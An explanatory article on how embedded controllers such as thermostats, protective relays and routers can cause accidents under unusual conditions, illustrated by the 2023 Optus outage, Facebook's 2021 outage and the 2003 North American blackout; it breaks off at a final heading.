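# Automatic controllers in routers, power grids, vehicles and appliances, and the accidents they cause when they react to unusual conditions

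## What an embedded controller does and how it can go wrong

An embedded controller is a computer or circuit inside a machine that reads local inputs and operates the machine by a stored rule or model. Thermostats, car brakes, internet routers and the relays that protect power lines all contain one. These controllers usually prevent damage and injury, but they can cause accidents in conditions their designers did not foresee. Some cars have braked hard for obstacles that were not there. On 28 April 2025, a cascade of generator disconnections helped to black out mainland Spain and Portugal, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reported that the collapse took less than 90 seconds and left more than 50 million people without electricity.

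### The control cycle

A thermostat's set point is the temperature the occupant has chosen, such as 20 °C. The thermostat measures the air temperature, compares it with the set point, switches the heater on or off, and measures again. Engineers call this loop feedback because the heater changes the temperature, and the new temperature determines what the heater does next. The thermostat doesn't need a weather forecast or information about open windows, because if cold air comes in, the reading falls and the heater runs for longer.

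A thermostat switches the heater on slightly below the set point and off slightly above it. ESPHome's *Thermostat Climate Controller*, the documentation of an open-source thermostat program, gives a default margin of 0.5 °C on each side. Suppose the set point is 20 °C, the heater is off and the room is cooling. The thermostat does nothing at 19.8 °C and switches the heater on at 19.5 °C. The radiator needs a few minutes to warm up, so the room may dip to 19.4 °C first. The room then warms past 20 °C with the heater still running, and the thermostat switches the heater off at 20.5 °C. The radiator is still hot, so the room warms further, to perhaps 20.7 °C. It then cools past 20 °C with the heater off until it reaches 19.5 °C and the cycle starts again. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* notes that in a well-insulated house the temperature takes much longer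 to fall than to rise.

The values 19.5 and 20.5 are thresholds, input values at which the controller acts. The use of separate on and off points is called hysteresis. Between the two points, the heater stays in the state it was last switched to, on or off, as the course notes *Relay Control* explain. With a single threshold at 20 °C, a reading that wavered between 19.9 and 20.1 °C would turn the heater on and off in quick succession, a fault that engineers call chattering. *Relay Control* gives the typical hysteresis of a home heating thermostat as 0.5 to 1 °F (roughly 0.3 to 0.6 °C). A narrower gap keeps the room temperature steadier, but it also makes the equipment switch more often and wear faster, according to Schneider Electric's *Switching On/Off (2-Point Control)* (2024).

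Designers can also add a time delay. A sample ESPHome configuration for an air conditioner requires it to run for at least 300 seconds at a time and to rest for at least 300 seconds between runs. Such limits restrict the controller's authority, which means how far, how fast and how often it may move what it controls. A delay before acting lets a controller ignore a brief disturbance, such as a door that stands open for ten seconds, but it also postpones the response to a lasting one. This hardly matters when the controller is cooling a living room, but it can matter a great deal when there is a short circuit.

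### Acting once, and acting alone

A thermostat regulates temperature by adjusting the heating for as long as it has power. If it switches at the wrong moment, it corrects the mistake after the next measurements, and only a little warmth is lost. A protective function is an automatic action meant to keep equipment or people from harm, such as disconnecting a circuit or braking a car. It may stay inactive for years until danger arises, and then it acts once.

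The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids, makes much the same distinction. In its *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), protection systems disconnect equipment to isolate a fault or prevent damage, while control systems keep quantities such as voltage within limits. However, NERC also counts as control some schemes that disconnect equipment to benefit the grid as a whole.

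A household example of protection is the ground-fault circuit interrupter, which sits in or near a wall socket and compares the current flowing out to an appliance with the current coming back. In a sound circuit the two are equal. A difference means that some current is reaching the ground by another route, possibly through a person. At a difference of about 5 milliamperes, the interrupter trips (automatically disconnects the power) in as little as 1/40 of a second, according to OSHA's *Construction eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety agency. The disconnected circuit is the device's safe state, the condition a controller moves to when it detects trouble. Both currents are then zero, so the interrupter has no further reading that could show whether the danger was real. Someone has to investigate and press the reset button. Protection differs most from the thermostat in that feedback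 does not correct a mistaken trip.

Designers let such devices act without human approval mainly for speed. One fortieth of a second is 25 milliseconds, and a person needs roughly ten times as long just to begin reacting to a signal. The interrupter is meant to cut the current before it can affect the heartbeat, according to CPSC, the US regulator for consumer products.

The equivalent device on a power line is a protective relay, which measures current and voltage and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault. Fault currents can destroy equipment, and a fault that lasts too long can also keep the grid from returning to a stable state. Telephoning a control room would take too long. During the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio and eastern Michigan tripped within half a second, according to the log in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage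 Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

Five seconds later, relays had finished separating the north-eastern part of the grid from the rest. No operator took part, and the Task Force said the relays "performed exactly as they were designed to". The blackout did not seriously affect the areas south and west of the split. Automatic action that day therefore helped the failure spread within one region and helped keep it out of another.

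Distance is the other reason. The National Research Council's *Embedded, Everywhere* (2001), a study of networks of small computers inside physical objects, argued that such networks would be too large, and would have to adapt too quickly, for people to coordinate them. It added that gathering all the information in one place consumes energy and becomes impractical as the network grows. So a fast controller usually works from what its own sensors can measure, which makes it quick but leaves it without information about the rest of the system.

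### False trips and missed trips

A protective function can make two opposite errors. A false trip is a protective action taken when the danger is absent, and a missed trip is the lack of one when the danger is present. For the ground-fault interrupter the possibilities look like this:

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller acts** | Correct trip: the power goes off before a shock does harm | False trip: a sound freezer loses power and the food thaws |
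| **Controller does not act** | Missed trip: current goes on flowing through a person | Correct restraint: the freezer keeps running |

Power engineers have names for the two virtues involved. Dependability is the degree of certainty that a relay will operate correctly when a fault occurs, and security is the degree of certainty that it will not operate incorrectly. Timing counts as well. NERC's definition of a misoperation, which ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) sets out, covers a protection system that fails to operate, operates late, or operates when nothing requires it. (ReliabilityFirst is one of the regional bodies that oversee the reliability of the North American grid.)

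One threshold cannot prevent both errors when harmless leakage and dangerous shocks can produce the same reading. Suppose that damp but sound appliances on a circuit leak up to 7 milliamperes to the ground, and that a person who touches a faulty drill passes 4 milliamperes or more, depending on shoes and floor. The two ranges overlap between 4 and 7. With a threshold of 5, the interrupter trips on some damp days when there is no fault, and it misses shocks below 5. If the designer raises the threshold to 8, the false trips stop, but a person receiving a 7-milliampere shock is no longer protected. If the designer lowers it to 3, the interrupter trips on every shock, but also on many more damp days.

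To do better, the designer needs more information, such as a second kind of measurement. If the harmless disturbance is brief, the controller can also wait for it to pass. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), from the body that oversees grid reliability in western North America, suggests a small delay so that relays do not react to noise on their communication channels, provided that they still clear a real fault within the maximum safe time. Some dangers do not affect the measured quantity at all. If a person holds the live wire in one hand and the neutral wire in the other, the outgoing and returning currents still match. As OSHA points out, the interrupter will not protect that person. Changing its threshold would not help.

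Grid engineers lean towards tripping. WECC counted 104 misoperations in 2024 that came from wrong settings, logic errors or design errors: 95 unnecessary trips, 4 failures to trip and 5 slow trips. WECC infers from this that engineers generally choose dependability over security, since an unneeded trip usually does less harm than a fault that stays on the line and burns expensive equipment. That is probably right, but the counts alone do not prove it, because a relay is exposed to many more harmless disturbances and distant faults than faults on its own line. It therefore has more chances to trip unnecessarily than to miss a fault.

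A single error rate can hide how severe the errors are. In the last quarter of 2025, 4.3 per cent of protection operations in the west were misoperations, which WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* rates as favourable. But in six cases that quarter, more than usual, protection failed to trip or tripped slowly during a fault, which WECC regards as the more severe kind of error.

The preference for tripping also causes problems. *NERC MISOPS*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study for the US Department of Energy, found that unnecessary trips are by far the largest category of reported misoperations, and it cites the judgement that misoperations have made most cascading outages worse. A false trip may inconvenience nobody on a quiet day, but on a strained grid it removes a line or a generator when the others have no spare capacity. NERC therefore wants relay settings to allow for every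 load that the grid should be able to carry, including temporary extremes from which it can recover. Utilities do not always settle on a balance. They tend to make relays more sensitive after a missed trip, and are tempted to undo the change after a false trip some years later.

### Four ways to go wrong

Broken parts cause many failures, but not all. In ReliabilityFirst's region, component failures accounted for 44 per cent of misoperations between 2020 and 2024, and human errors in settings, logic, design or installation for 39 per cent. The rest had other or unknown causes. In the west, WECC attributed 57 per cent of misoperations in 2024 to human error and 32 per cent to component failure. So a large share of misoperations occurred in equipment that worked as its makers intended. For a related reason, the National Research Council separates reliability from safety. A reliable system meets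 its specification, while a safe one operates without causing an accident or an unacceptable loss. A system can be reliable but unsafe if its specification leaves something out.

Four kinds of error need no broken part.

**The sensor reading is wrong.** A working sensor can still give a false reading. Relays on high-voltage lines receive a scaled-down copy of the line current from a device called a current transformer. Technicians sometimes connect the transformer at the wrong ratio or with its polarity reversed, and WECC found that such wiring errors were the leading kind of mistake crews left behind in every year from 2020 to 2024. If the ratio is twice what it should be, the relay receives half the proper reading and will miss faults it should catch, even if its threshold is well chosen.

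**A controller can respond wrongly to a correct sensor reading.** Power engineers in New Brunswick had installed an automatic scheme to respond to the loss of the high-voltage link between Canada's Maritime provinces and New England. On 14 August 2003, a power surge and a rise in frequency triggered the scheme, and 380 megawatts of generation disconnected. The surge was real, but the Task Force established that the link had stayed intact throughout. *Historical Introduction*, a textbook chapter from Cambridge University Press, says that control is robust to specific types of situation and fragile to unforeseen ones, and that the two properties are linked.

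**An action can be right locally and harm the whole system.** When the load on a grid exceeds the generation, the frequency of the alternating current falls. Low frequency can damage a power station's turbines, so under-frequency protection disconnects the station. This protects the turbines but takes generation away from a grid that is already short of it. On the same afternoon in 2003, the area around Cleveland had lost its connections to the rest of the grid and its frequency was dropping. The Perry nuclear plant, which had been supplying 1,223 megawatts, then tripped on under-frequency, as designed according to the Task Force.

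**Many controllers act together.** Under-frequency protection disconnected units at Eastlake and Avon Lake, two other plants near Cleveland, in the same tenth of a second as Perry. The grid lost 2,107 megawatts from the three plants. In a common response like this, many controllers that share a setting take the same action at once because the same disturbance reaches all of them. Operators normally keep enough in reserve to replace one large plant, assuming that plants fail separately. A shared setting undermines that assumption, and testing one controller on a bench will not reveal the problem. *Embedded, Everywhere* makes the general point that testing individual components is insufficient, and its closing chapter adds that new elements in a network can cause unintended behaviour.

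Controllers can also act in a cascade, in which one controller's action creates the condition that makes the next one act. For example, when a line trips, its power shifts to a neighbouring line, whose relay can then reach its own threshold. Hysteresis and delay inside a single relay do not stop this, because each new reading is real and may last long enough to trigger the relay. Around Cleveland, automatic relays had already disconnected about 1,300 megawatts of customers' load, but this was not enough to bring supply and demand back into balance. Another 434 megawatts of load lost power once under-frequency relays had tripped the remaining generators.

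## Routers that cut themselves off: Optus, November 2023

Before dawn on 8 November 2023, about 90 routers at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, disconnected themselves from its core network as protection against an overload of routing information. *The Optus network outage*, a chapter of an Australian Senate inquiry's report, reports that an estimated 10.2 million subscribers lost phone or internet service. Most did not get it back until the afternoon.

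### How routers find a path, and why they have limits

A router is a computer that passes data from one network towards another. Each network uses a set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. The neighbours' routers build their tables of routes from these announcements, because the internet has no central map.

Suppose network A owns a block of addresses, called a prefix, and announces it to its neighbour B. B adds its own network number and passes the announcement to C, whose routers now list a path to A through B. They may also receive a longer path through D and E, which they keep in reserve. If the link between A and B fails, B withdraws its route and C's routers automatically switch to the longer path. Martinho and Strickx explain in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, an article for the internet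 company Cloudflare, that other networks can't find a network that doesn't announce its prefixes.

Routers pass changes on to their neighbours, so a mistake can spread as easily as a correction. One such mistake is splitting large blocks of addresses into small ones. A block of 65,536 addresses needs one entry in a routing table, but it needs 256 entries if a network announces it as 256 blocks of 256 addresses. A network that did this with 1,000 such blocks would send its neighbours 256,000 routes instead of 1,000.

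A router has a fixed amount of memory and processing power, and a flood of routes can exhaust both if nothing limits how many it accepts. The router may then slow down, drop routes that customers need, or crash. After a crash it restarts, receives the same routes from its neighbours and can crash again. By then it may have passed the flood on to other routers. STIG Viewer's *Cisco IOS XR Router RTR Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2024), a list of security settings for one family of routers, therefore requires a limit on the number of routes accepted from each outside neighbour.

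Cisco, which makes the routers, advises operators to set the limit a little above the number of routes a neighbour normally sends. If a neighbour normally sends 10,000 routes, an operator might set a limit of 12,000, with a warning at 90 per cent. The router would then log a warning above 10,800 routes and, above 12,000, end the BGP session, the standing connection over which the two routers exchange routes. When a Nokia router ends a session this way, it deletes every route it had received from that neighbour, according to Nokia's *BGP Prefix Limit per Address Family*.

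On a Cisco router, the session stays down until an operator clears it, unless the operator has enabled an automatic restart. The operator can also set the router to log a message and keep the session open, but then the limit no longer protects it. Ending the session protects the router with little disruption as long as the flood comes from one neighbour, because the router can still use routes from the others.

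### From an upgrade to a national outage

Optus revised its explanation several times in the days after the outage. Its submission to the Senate gave more detail than its earlier statements, as iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings* reported. Together with the company's testimony, it gives this sequence:

1. Singtel, the parent company of Optus, carried out a planned software upgrade at a North American site of its internet exchange, STiX. The Singtel router that normally supplied Optus with routes was out of service for the work.
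2. Optus began to receive routes from another Singtel router instead. The replacement link had a different configuration, according to Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, then the chief executive of Optus.
3. At about 4.05 am, an unexpectedly large amount of routing information arrived over this link and spread through several layers of the Optus network.
4. It exceeded the limits on about 90 provider edge routers, the machines that connect customers' services to the core. These limits were Cisco's default settings.
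5. Each of the 90 routers disconnected itself from the core.

Cloudflare's measurements provide some outside evidence for the surge. They show a sharp rise in BGP announcements from Optus at about 4 am, as cited in Gregory (2023), *An Analysis of the Optus National Outage and Recommendations for Enhanced Regulation*.

The equipment logs contained alerts about routes in IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems. An old Cisco manual gives default limits of 131,072 routes per neighbour for IPv6 and 524,288 for the older system, IPv4. The lower IPv6 limit might explain the alerts, but Optus's routers may have had different defaults.

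A route limit normally ends the session with one neighbour, but these routers lost the whole core, most likely because the surge reached them from the core itself. An edge router that drops an outside network can still use other paths, but without its own core it has nowhere to send its customers' data. Optus's later changes to its gateway routers, which connect it to other networks, fit this explanation. It reconfigured them so that large changes in routing information would no longer spread inwards, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*.

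Each router compared the incoming routes with its own limit and had no information about what the other 89 were doing. Optus had counted on routers in one place to take over from those in another, but the same surge reached both and exceeded their limits. The routers therefore all responded in the same way, and similar settings had the same effect on data centres in Virginia.

It may also have been a false trip. If the 90 routers had enough memory for more routes, they disconnected unnecessarily. Otherwise, they might have crashed without the limits, and the network might have failed anyway. Bayer Rosmarin conceded that the network should have coped with the change, which suggests a false trip, but Gregory complained in December 2023 that Optus had not released enough technical information for outsiders to understand its core network.

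### Twelve hours to reconnect

Optus's engineers took more than six hours to find a remedy. They pursued six theories at once, including a cyberattack, an authentication fault and a problem at an outside supplier. They also suspected the company's own overnight work and reversed it, with no effect. The alerts about IPv6 routes led them to the routers, and at 10.21 am they found that resetting the routing connections restored service. According to iTnews, 150 engineers and technicians worked on the problem directly, supported by another 250 staff and five equipment suppliers.

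Technicians then had to reboot about 100 devices by hand at 14 locations. A router that has disconnected from the core cannot receive commands sent through the core, so engineers need another way to reach it, and Gregory argues that Optus should have had one. Operators can connect their routers to a separate control network that keeps working when the main one fails, and equipment for switching a router's power off and on remotely has existed for more than 30 years. Gregory infers that Optus either had no separate control network or had one that did not work that day.

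Home internet connections began to return at 10.38 am. By 2 pm, 98 per cent of mobile sites were working again, and by 4 pm 99 per cent of customers had service. The engineers deliberately added to the delay by letting traffic back in gradually, because millions of phones signing on at once could have overloaded the mobile core.

An automatic restart might have shortened the outage if the surge had been brief. If it had continued, the routers would have reconnected, exceeded their limits and disconnected again after each interval, which Cisco lets operators set from one minute to 65,535 minutes (about 45 days).

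### Upgrade, default, redundancy or testing

On 13 November, Optus first attributed the outage to changes in routing information after a software upgrade at an international network. Singtel replied three days later that its upgrade was not the root cause. Optus then called the upgrade the trigger and the configuration of its own routers the root cause. The later explanation is more convincing because operators routinely take links out of service for maintenance, and they keep spare links so that customers will not notice.

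The default limits explain more of the outage. Cisco said its routers had performed as configured, and Optus did not dispute this. A manufacturer can't know how many routes a particular network will carry, so a default is a guess that the operator is supposed to check. Bayer Rosmarin told the Senate committee that her team had not known about the failsafe. iTnews pointed out that Optus's submission did not explain why the company had used the defaults or for how long. A higher limit would probably have prevented this outage, provided the routers could hold the extra routes, but a surge that exceeded the higher limit would still have disconnected them all.

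Gregory puts more weight on missing redundancy. The Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency* reports that Optus told the committee it had plenty of redundancy: at least three fibre routes between the major cities, several exchanges, and the ability to switch mobile traffic between parts of the country. These claims may all be true, but the spare routers disconnected along with the rest.

One of Gregory's remedies has the same weakness. He recommends standby devices that run the previous configuration and can take over after a bad update. They would help if someone had just entered a wrong setting, but the limits at Optus were factory defaults, so a standby router would probably have had them too.

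Optus also regularly ran 42 tests of its backup arrangements, had simulated the loss of a whole state, and had finished a major review of its network architecture in October 2023, the month before the outage. None of its reviews identified the risk that all 90 routers would shut themselves down together. The tests Optus described dealt with the loss of part of the network. To find this fault, engineers would have had to send too many routes to a group of routers running their real settings and count how many disconnected.

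So the documents suggest that the upgrade started the surge, nothing at the border stopped it, and unexamined limits turned it into a national outage. Most of this evidence comes from Optus. The Australian Government commissioned a review from Richard Bean, a former deputy chair of the communications regulator, but his remit covered emergency calls, customer communications and complaints, not the technical cause.

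### Facebook's name servers, October 2021

Two years before the Optus outage, Facebook's name servers cut themselves off under a different rule. Name servers translate a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address that a computer needs. Facebook keeps them at its smaller sites and announces their addresses to the rest of the internet through BGP. A name server that cannot reach the company's data centres withdraws its announcements, because the loss of contact suggests a bad network connection (Facebook, 2021). This works well when one site has a fault, since users' queries can go to a healthy site instead.

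On 4 October 2021 every site had the same fault. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces it to the system that manages the capacity of the backbone, the network linking the company's data centres. During maintenance, a faulty command got past the tool that should have blocked it and took down the entire backbone, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes. All the name servers lost contact with the data centres and withdrew their routes, because the rule had no exception for when no healthy site remained.

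Martinho and Strickx observed the effects from outside Facebook's network. Facebook sent a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC, and its domain name stopped working about ten minutes later and did not return until 21:20. Because apps and people kept retrying, services that look up internet names for users received 30 times as many queries as usual, which risked slowing down other websites.

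Gregory likens the Optus outage to Facebook's and suggests that a flood of BGP announcements can make servers and routers disconnect. That fits Optus but not Facebook, whose name servers lost their connection to the backbone and then withdrew their routes. A limit on incoming routes would not have prevented the Facebook outage.

The withdrawal of Facebook's name servers also mattered less than the routers' protective disconnection at Optus, which caused the outage there. Facebook's backbone was down, which cut off its data centres from each other and from the internet, so a user who obtained the right address would still have had trouble reaching the service. BTW Media, citing Facebook's engineers, reports that the company's staff lost normal access to their data centres and internal tools, so they, like Optus's staff, had to make repairs without the network they were repairing.

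### Phones that did not change networks

The most dangerous effect of the Optus outage was on calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number. The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), reported in *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024) that 2,145 people could not reach the service and that Optus then failed to carry out 369 of the welfare checks required after such calls. Optus paid more than 12 million Australian dollars in penalties.

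Optus first reported 228 failed calls, then 229, and in January 2024 raised its count to at least 2,697. An employee had searched the records with a wrong parameter, so the first welfare checks missed most of the callers.

As well as disrupting emergency calls, the outage stopped Melbourne's trains for an hour because drivers could not talk to the control centre. It disrupted phone services at 70 hospitals and clinics run by one private company and affected an estimated 400,000 small businesses. About half of the payment terminals on the network could not switch to another provider.

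Emergency calls should still have worked after Optus lost its core, because a phone that cannot use its own network can place an emergency call through a rival's. Engineers call this camping on. Ordinary roaming would not have worked that day, because Optus's core has to confirm who a customer is before another network will accept the phone, but camping on does not need this check. Telstra, the rival company that answers Triple Zero calls, told the Senate that its service had worked normally and that it had received calls from Optus customers.

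A phone camps on to another network only if it stops trying its own, so a mobile tower that loses its connection to the core network should stop transmitting, or "wilt". Optus's 4G and 5G towers wilted automatically, but some of its older 3G equipment kept transmitting although it could not carry calls. Some phones within range tried to call through those towers, received an error signal and did not look for another network, according to passages of Bean's report quoted in ABC's *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information* (2024). Other phones switched networks, and their calls got through.

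The 3G towers did not shut themselves off when they should have (a missed trip). The phones then relied on the towers' strong signal, which was misleading because it normally means that the network behind a tower works. Bean based this explanation on information from Optus and other companies, and his expert advisers supported it. He attributed the failed calls to the combination of the towers, the loss of the core and the phones' behaviour.

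### Australian rules since the outage

The Australian Government (2024) accepted all 18 of Bean's recommendations. The most direct one requires operators to wilt their towers when the towers lose their connection to the core network, and the government wanted stronger obligations in force by 30 June 2025. Another calls for tests every six months of the whole path of an emergency call, including how phones behave during different kinds of outage. The government asked the industry to write a code for these tests within a year, and said it would consider regulating if no robust code appeared.

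The government also agreed that operators should share live information about outages with the emergency services and report the causes of a major outage to the regulator. A new "custodian" would oversee the whole Triple Zero system. Bean also recommended that operators be able to reach their network management tools remotely when the core is down, which would address the problem that sent technicians to 14 sites. He made no recommendation on how operators should set route limits.

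Optus had a separate Triple Zero outage on 18 September 2025, although it had expected the closure of its 3G network to prevent a repeat of the earlier failed emergency calls. ACMA opened an investigation under the same rules that Optus had broken in 2023. Only 66 callers were able to connect to another network, according to an AAP report on Kerry Schott's review for Optus. Some phones took 40 to 60 seconds to switch, and Schott doubted that people in an emergency would wait that long on a silent line.

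iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* adds that the choice a phone makes depends on its model, on timing settings in the network and on how the two interact. Standards written for 2G and 3G may not have kept up with this. Bean had recommended a review of all the legislation on Triple Zero, and the Australian Government's *Terms of Reference* (2026) set out the scope of that review in March 2026.

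## Relays that mistook an overload for a short circuit: North America, August 2003

Twenty years before the Optus outage, an unsuitable limit on a power line's relay helped to cause a blackout across parts of eight US states and Ontario. Shortly after 4 pm on 14 August 2003, the relay disconnected a heavily loaded line in Ohio that had no short circuit. Within about seven minutes the failure had spread across an area with an estimated 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Relays of the same type caused much of the spread.

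### How a relay estimates the distance to a fault

The device in Ohio was a distance relay, the most common protective device on transmission lines. It measures the voltage and current at one end of a line and divides the voltage by the current to get the apparent impedance, in ohms, which is how strongly everything beyond the relay seems to oppose the current. In a short circuit the current rises and the voltage falls, so the apparent impedance drops sharply. It drops furthest when the fault is close, because a short stretch of wire has less impedance than a long one. The relay can therefore estimate the distance to the fault.

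Suppose a line has an impedance of 30 ohms from end to end. A short circuit halfway along gives a reading of about 15 ohms. Engineers usually give the relay three thresholds, called zones, each with its own delay. The ohm values below are illustrative, but the reaches and delays follow the Task Force's description.

| Zone | Reach | Threshold for this line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 per cent of the line | 24 ohms | None |
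| 2 | The whole line and slightly beyond | 36 ohms | Slight |
| 3 | Well beyond the far end | 75 ohms | 1 to 2 seconds |

Zone 1 stops short of the far end because the measurement isn't exact, and the relay should not open its line for a fault on the next one. Zone 2 covers the remaining fifth. Zone 3 is a backup for other equipment. If a fault occurs on a neighbouring line and the relay or circuit breaker there fails, the zone 3 relay disconnects its own line to stop feeding the fault. It waits longest so that the nearer equipment can act first. Otherwise it would disconnect a healthy line whenever a neighbouring line had a fault.

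To reach that far, zone 3 needs a high threshold, which brings it close to the readings that a heavy load can produce. For a three-phase line, the apparent impedance is

Z = V / (√3 × I)

where V is the voltage between two of the three wires and I is the current in each wire. A 345-kilovolt line that carries 1,000 amperes at full voltage gives 345,000 / (1.732 × 1,000), or about 199 ohms. This is far above the threshold of 75. Now suppose that several neighbouring lines have tripped. The current rises to 2,500 amperes and the voltage sags to 293 kilovolts, 85 per cent of normal. The result is 293,000 / (1.732 × 2,500), or about 68 ohms. The relay waits for a second or two, the reading stays below 75, and the relay opens a line that has no fault.

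The low voltage matters as much as the high current in this example. At the full 345 kilovolts, 2,500 amperes would give about 80 ohms and the line would stay connected. The delay does not prevent the disconnection, because an overload can last for many minutes.

Real relays also respond to how far the current lags behind the voltage. It lags much more in a short circuit than under an ordinary load, so engineers can give a relay a long reach for faults and a shorter one for loads. This reduces the overlap but does not remove it. A strained grid carries more reactive power (which supports the voltage but does no useful work), making the current lag further. On the Ohio line, the reactive flow had risen to almost ten times its level earlier in the day.

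### An afternoon without alarms

The trouble began around Cleveland and Akron, in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy. At 1.31 pm a 597-megawatt generating unit at Eastlake shut down. It had been supporting the falling voltage, and its protection disconnected it before its windings could overheat. FirstEnergy then had to import more power, but the grid was still secure. The Task Force calculated that just before 3.05 pm the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures.

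By then FirstEnergy's operators had no working alarms. The alarm software had stalled shortly after 2.14 pm while processing an alarm, and unprocessed data piled up. The main server failed at 2.41 pm. Its programs moved automatically to a backup server, but the alarm program was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 3.08 pm. Its diagnostic checks found nothing wrong, and the technicians did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

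The operators took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was working normally. When American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, phoned to report that a shared line had briefly tripped, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the information. The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, could not give an effective warning either. Its software for predicting overloads was not working for most of the afternoon, at first because an analyst had turned off the automatic timer to fix a fault and forgotten to turn it back on.

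Between 3.05 and 3.41 pm, FirstEnergy lost three of its 345-kilovolt lines because they touched trees. Power lines sag when they heat up, but the Task Force blamed the trees, which had grown into the lines' clearance space. The lines were carrying only 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings. A tree-trimming crew saw one of the contacts. Each contact caused a real short circuit, so the relays tripped correctly.

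Each time a line tripped, more power moved to the remaining lines. At 3.39 pm the area's smaller 138-kilovolt lines began to fail as well, several after sagging onto other wires or trees. Sixteen eventually went out of service, which cut off about 600 megawatts of customers' load. It was 3.42 pm before an operator told the technicians that the alarms were not working.

### From one line to 265 power plants

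The Sammis-Star line was the last 345-kilovolt path from south-eastern to northern Ohio. According to the Task Force, it was carrying 120 per cent of its rated current, and the voltage at its Star end had dropped to about 91 per cent of normal. Using FirstEnergy's rating for the line, this is roughly 2,630 amperes at 313 kilovolts, which gives an apparent impedance of about 69 ohms. A zone 3 relay opened the line at 4:05:57 pm.

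The Task Force found no short circuit and no major power swing at that moment, so the trip was false, although the relay had operated as designed. NERC's investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, calls the loss of Sammis-Star a "seminal event", after which the failures began to spread beyond north-eastern Ohio.

Power for Cleveland now had to come from the west and through Michigan, which overloaded the lines there. In less than five minutes, thirteen more important lines tripped in the same way. Some had zone 2 relays that engineers had set to reach far beyond the end of the line, like a zone 3 relay but with no deliberate delay. The relays' similar settings helped the cascade spread, because each overloaded line had a relay that could not distinguish an overload from a distant fault.

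At first the grid settled after each loss. Then, at 4.10 pm, Cleveland lost its last 345-kilovolt link to Pennsylvania along the southern shore of Lake Erie. The only major route left for power to Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit was around the north of the lake, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped to 3,700 megawatts in about a second. Voltages fell across New York and Ontario while currents rose, and more relays responded as if there were faults.

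Most of the generating units that shut down did so late in the sequence. More than 508 units at 265 plants had stopped by 4.13 pm, but only 29 had stopped before Cleveland was cut off from Pennsylvania. Another 431 tripped after the north-east had broken into separate electrical islands, where supply and demand no longer matched.

The Task Force concluded that some generators had disconnected in conditions that did not justify it. Some had undervoltage relays set to act at 90 per cent of normal voltage or higher, although the Task Force saw no reason for a threshold above 80 per cent. It could not fully explain the early disconnections because the owners of 40 per cent of the generators that went offline during or after the cascade gave no useful information about the cause.

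The blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts of load. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* reports 800 rescues of people from lifts.

The best-supported figures on deaths come from New York City. Anderson and Bell found that non-accidental deaths there rose by 25 per cent and the risk of death stayed high throughout the month, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* also cites a rise of about 122 per cent in accidental deaths, which are normally a small share of all deaths. These percentages do not give a death toll for the whole blackout, because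 other places differed in population and in how long they lost power.

### What the relays caused and what they prevented

The Task Force blamed FirstEnergy for not studying the weaknesses of its grid, not recognising that conditions were getting worse, and letting trees grow too close to its lines. It also faulted the regional coordinators for failing to give effective help. It did not blame the zone 2 and zone 3 relays for starting the blackout, but it was certain that they had greatly expanded it and made it spread faster.

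That conclusion rests on an estimate of what would have happened without those trips. An overloaded line heats up gradually and might have stayed in service for 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something. One 138-kilovolt line near Canton had lasted about 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating. The Task Force thought the grid might have remained stable for 15 minutes to an hour. In that time, operators or automatic equipment could have disconnected some customers to keep power on for the rest. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped could have prevented the wider blackout.

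It is less certain that anyone would have used the extra time. FirstEnergy had already had an hour since losing the first of the three lines that touched trees. It had no automatic scheme for cutting load when the voltage fell, and its operators could disconnect only a few customers by remote control. But they were beginning to understand the situation. At about 3.45 pm the shift supervisor had told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. The relays probably removed a real chance of limiting the blackout, but nobody can say how good that chance was.

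The relays also prevented much damage to lines and turbines. Excessive current can melt aluminium conductors. A power station that disconnects in time can help restore the grid, but one with a broken turbine may be out of service for months.

Some false trips protected the electricity supply. Two lines between Pennsylvania and New York were 285 and 333 kilometres long, so their thresholds for zone 1, which normally covers only nearby faults, were unusually high. When the power surge arrived, the relays opened both lines immediately, although neither had a fault. This helped shield Pennsylvania and the states beyond it. Zone 1 relays also cut off north-western Ontario, which kept its power.

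Most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces stayed on too, as did an electrical island in western New York that served about 5,700 megawatts of demand. Operators used this island as a base for restoring power to Ontario and the rest of New York.

No one had planned where the grid would split. The Task Force concluded that a special scheme to separate the regions deliberately would not have worked. The separation might itself have caused damaging power swings, and no measurement that day would have triggered the scheme in time.

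### A test for relay settings

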